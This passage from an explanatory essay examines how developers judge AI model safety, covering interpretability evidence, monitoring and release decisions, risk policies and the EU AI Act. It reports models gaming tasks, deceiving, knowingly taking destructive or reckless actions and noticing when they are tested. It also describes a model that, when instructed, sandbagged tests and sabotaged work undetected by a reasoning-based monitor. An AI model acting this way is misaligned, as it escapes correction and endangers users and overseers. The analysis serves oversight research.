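Tracing bad behaviour to its source was harder. The researchers found that cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased late in training, while deception and destructive actions had become slightly less common. Comparing the model's features at different stages did little to explain these changes, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different times. A simple text search of the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behaviour sometimes worked better, turning up examples that had directly reinforced it.

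Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to the incidents and considers the final model greatly improved. It then decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, and let only selected organisations use it, to find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic restricted access because it had given the model systems to break into and found it skilled at hacking. Neither interpretability nor any requirement of Anthropic's safety policy prompted the decision.

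Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as probably its riskiest. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Understanding the model's intentions better would not make the situations it works in any safer, so Anthropic also advised its partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

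Internal evidence did help Anthropic to judge its own tests. The descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In real coding work by staff, they suggested this in only 7 of the model's roughly 2,700 turns. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a long transcript contains many turns and counts if any one of them shows a sign of awareness. Anthropic thought 29% was low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaved in unusual situations. However, a second method, a probe for test awareness, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so the 29% figure is not a reliable basis for that conclusion.

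### Why the risk rating rose

In June 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic (2026) reported interpretability evidence that it was aware at the time that it was overstepping. The company nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low.

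A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model against that rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment problems. Reusing evidence like this makes sense when two models are similar, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second.

That first assessment soon looked too optimistic. By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it had raised the rating from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Lindsey also cited the need to investigate models' attacks on real computer systems as one reason the interpretability team changed its priorities.

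Anthropic had known for months that its models sometimes recognised an action as forbidden and took it anyway, but it raised the rating only after incidents had come to light. That may be reasonable, because a feature for rule-breaking is weak evidence of how much harm a model will do, whereas an incident gives a lower limit on that harm. Still, Anthropic did not raise the rating on evidence from inside the model alone.

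### OpenAI relies mainly on tests and monitoring

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a developer can argue for a release with little help from interpretability. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached. The seven points OpenAI presents as most important about the launch concern the model's behaviour in tests, its resistance to manipulation, the security around it and the monitoring of its work, and none of them relies on reading the model's activations.

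Well before Astra's public release, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after what it calls the Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models and data). It encrypted the saved copies of Astra and required the model to go through alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent. A monitor tracked all of the model's tool use and alerted people who could stop the model. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that lacked these protections.

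Most of these measures would work just as well on a model that nobody understood. Encryption makes a model harder to steal whatever its aims are, and a person who stops a harmful job does not need to know why the model started it. The weak point is the monitor, which depends partly on the model's written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

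OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thought the danger might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also had evidence that Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor when nobody told it to evade anything. These are fair reasons to release the model, because they lead us to expect that the monitor will seldom be needed, but they don't make the monitor any better at catching a model trying to evade it.

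Anthropic has more information but faces the same difficulty. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it measured hidden test awareness but, as cheema complained, gave little idea of how that awareness affected the model's behaviour.

### Could a policy set a pass mark?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions required the company to decide which "AI Safety Level" of protection each model needed. It did this mainly by testing whether the model had crossed thresholds of dangerous ability. In the third version, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic kept some thresholds but put more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which it publishes in regular risk reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, the company must explain how the new model changes the analysis.

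Interpretability can contribute to that judgement, but the requirements Anthropic describes in the Mythos Preview card do not include any particular interpretability result, so no finding about a model's features would automatically stop a release. The policy changed partly because outside tests also have limits. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many objective tests of dangerous abilities that those tests could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic acknowledged that its conclusions increasingly depended on subjective judgement.

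A strict rule might seem safer than a judgement made by people who want to release the model. For example, a company could promise not to release any model whose deception features are unusually active. The trouble lies in deciding what counts as unusual. In monitoring the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged a session if a feature's highest activity was in the top 1% of a comparison set. By definition, each feature would flag about 1% of perfectly ordinary sessions. With 50 features that varied independently, the share of ordinary sessions flagged by at least one would be

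1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

Many of those alarms would have harmless causes, such as the model reading a story about a liar. Anthropic's researchers had to discard whole groups of flagged sessions for similar reasons. A rule that blocked a release after any alarm would block every release unless people could dismiss alarms, which would bring back the judgement the rule was meant to replace.

A more workable rule would require a specific investigation but not a specific result. A company could commit to rerunning its main tests with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed and publishing both sets of figures, as Anthropic did in part for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If the model behaved much worse in the rerun, the company would have to explain publicly why it was releasing the model anyway.

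### What the law requires

For high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, the European Union's AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The Act does not require anyone to find out how a neural network works internally. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses like lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

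The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank that refused someone a loan might meet this requirement by saying that a model had scored the application and that heavy debts and missed payments had counted most against it. This corresponds to the middle grade of understanding, which is knowing what information the model used. The bank would not have to know what the model did with the postcode, although laws against discrimination might give it a reason to find out.

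Developers of the most capable general models have different duties under the Act. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any serious risks to society and report serious incidents. A developer could do all of this without examining a model's internal activations. In the United States, no federal law required internal inspection as of early December 2026. Members of Congress had proposed giving the government power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, but evaluators could rely on outside tests alone.

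The pace of change since 2025 supports Amodei's view that it was too early to require companies by law to scan their models' internals. In February 2026, Anthropic was using tools it called activation oracles. By April it had renamed them activation verbalisers and was about to publish the training method under a third name. A law that specified the best tool of early 2025 would probably have made companies train sparse autoencoders for jobs that a simple probe does better.

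The best argument for a legal requirement is that, without one, companies that examine their models can end up at a disadvantage. Anthropic examined its models voluntarily and then had to tell the public that the models seemed to know when they were breaking rules. A company that never looks has no such findings to disclose, and customers or regulators may treat its silence as a good sign. The disclosure rules that Amodei preferred would reduce this disadvantage without writing a particular method into law.

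Even with disclosure, the company would still choose what to look for and how to describe what it finds. Outside auditors could check, but they would need access to the weights, as Casper and colleagues argue, and enough time to use it. Apollo's few days with early versions of Opus 4.6 were not enough. A law could give auditors that time without requiring particular tools.
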